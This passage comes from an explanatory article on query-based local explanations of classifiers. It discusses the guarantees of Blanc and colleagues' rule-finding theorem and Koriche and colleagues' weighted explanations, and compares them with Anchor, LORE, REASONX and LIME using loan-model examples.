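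The proof depends on averaging over instances. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the implicit tree must match the model on all but 0.25% of inputs. The mismatches may be concentrated in a few leaves, but at most 10% of inputs can be in leaves where the tree is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. For nearly all the others, the path is a rule with a precision of at least 97.5%.

So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will succeed for any particular person. If a model predicts fraud for 1% of inputs, the algorithm could fail for all of them and still meet its guarantee. The theorem also assumes yes/no features and equally likely inputs. Blanc and colleagues believe neither assumption is essential, but their proof relies on both.

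The bound is far too loose to predict the length of a real rule. It grows with the sixth power of the average length and at least the 27th power of 1/(εδ), according to the exponents in the proof. With an average length of 2 and the values above, the bound is more than 10⁶⁰ conditions, before an unspecified constant factor. The algorithm may do far better in practice, as it does on the small example, but the paper contains no experiments.

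The theorem is also consistent with the proofs that short rules are hard to find. Those proofs concern finding the shortest rule for any given instance, whereas the theorem allows for failure on some instances and compares the length of the rules for the rest with an average.

### Weights instead of conditions

Koriche and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every instance, but their explanations are not if-then rules. Each explanation gives weights to at most k features, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output for the instance. Features are coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. In one example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The weights are −0.03 for a low debt ratio and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years. The applicant has a low debt ratio but a shorter credit history, so the sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08.

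The explanation applies to all inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. It can cover more inputs than a rule on the same features, because changes to two features may cancel out. The relevance error is the average squared difference between the model's outputs for the covered inputs and its output for the instance, divided by 4. For a yes/no model, this is the share of covered inputs with a different prediction, which equals one minus the precision.

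Relevance error is hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises fidelity error, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over all sampled inputs, again divided by 4. The samples come from a distribution centred on the instance, and a larger σ keeps them closer to it. Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The factor comes from the probability that a sample is covered. A sample keeps the instance's values on all k features with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and such a sample is always covered, so the probability of coverage is at least this high. In the worst case, the entire fidelity error comes from covered inputs, and dividing the error by this minimum probability gives the bound.

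Our loan model shows how loose the bound can be. If "high income" and "no past default" each have a weight of 1/2, the approved applicant's sum is 1, which equals the model's output for an approval. Only applicants with both features have the same sum, and the model approves them all, so the relevance error is zero. If all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0), the fidelity error is 0.125 and the factor is 4, so the bound allows an error of up to 50%. At σ = 2, each feature differs from the instance in about 12% of samples, and the bound falls to 6.8%. A useful guarantee may therefore cover only a small neighbourhood. The distribution also changes each feature independently, so it can produce the same impossible combinations as Anchor's sampler.

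Unlike Anchor, this method can draw all its samples before the search begins. It then looks for the best weights on that fixed sample, using either an exact solver or a faster approximate algorithm. In the exact version, the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of features and doesn't depend on σ. No query depends on the result of another, so users can run them all in parallel, which isn't possible with KL-LUCB. The solver proved its solution optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest ones.

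In the experiments, both versions had lower relevance error than LIME. Koriche and colleagues left Anchor out because it doesn't return weights, so their results don't show whether the weights describe a model more reliably than an anchor does.

### What queries can't establish

Some limits would remain even with a perfect search. A rule that leaves 30 yes/no features free covers more than a billion inputs, and in an arbitrary model any one of them could be the only exception. Without other knowledge of the model, someone would have to query them all to be certain that the rule always holds. Blanc and colleagues therefore accept a small share of exceptions. Proving by queries alone that a rule has no exceptions takes few queries only if something is already known about the model, such as that it is monotonic.

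Querying a model also doesn't show which features it tested to reach its prediction, so the rules from LORE and REASONX can include features the model didn't test, too. The rules come from a path in the fitted tree, which may test different features from the model.

Coarse intervals, by contrast, are avoidable even for an explainer that relies on queries. In the age example, the model predicts yes at 38 and no at 48. Querying it at 43, 40 and 41 shows that the boundary is just above 40. With more features the boundary may move, so locating it takes more queries, but an explainer still doesn't have to use the quartiles of the training data.

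Explainers that read the model directly can also depend on a distribution. Izza and colleagues could read their decision trees in full, but they still had to decide how much weight to give each input before they could calculate a precision. Finding the shortest rule also remains difficult when the whole model is known.

It is less clear how many queries a good rule requires. A user can confirm an exception-free rule at the 95% level with 59 samples, but Anchor and LORE may use thousands to find one. The comparisons of LORE and REASONX with Anchor don't include query counts, and Blanc and colleagues' bound is too loose to be a realistic estimate.
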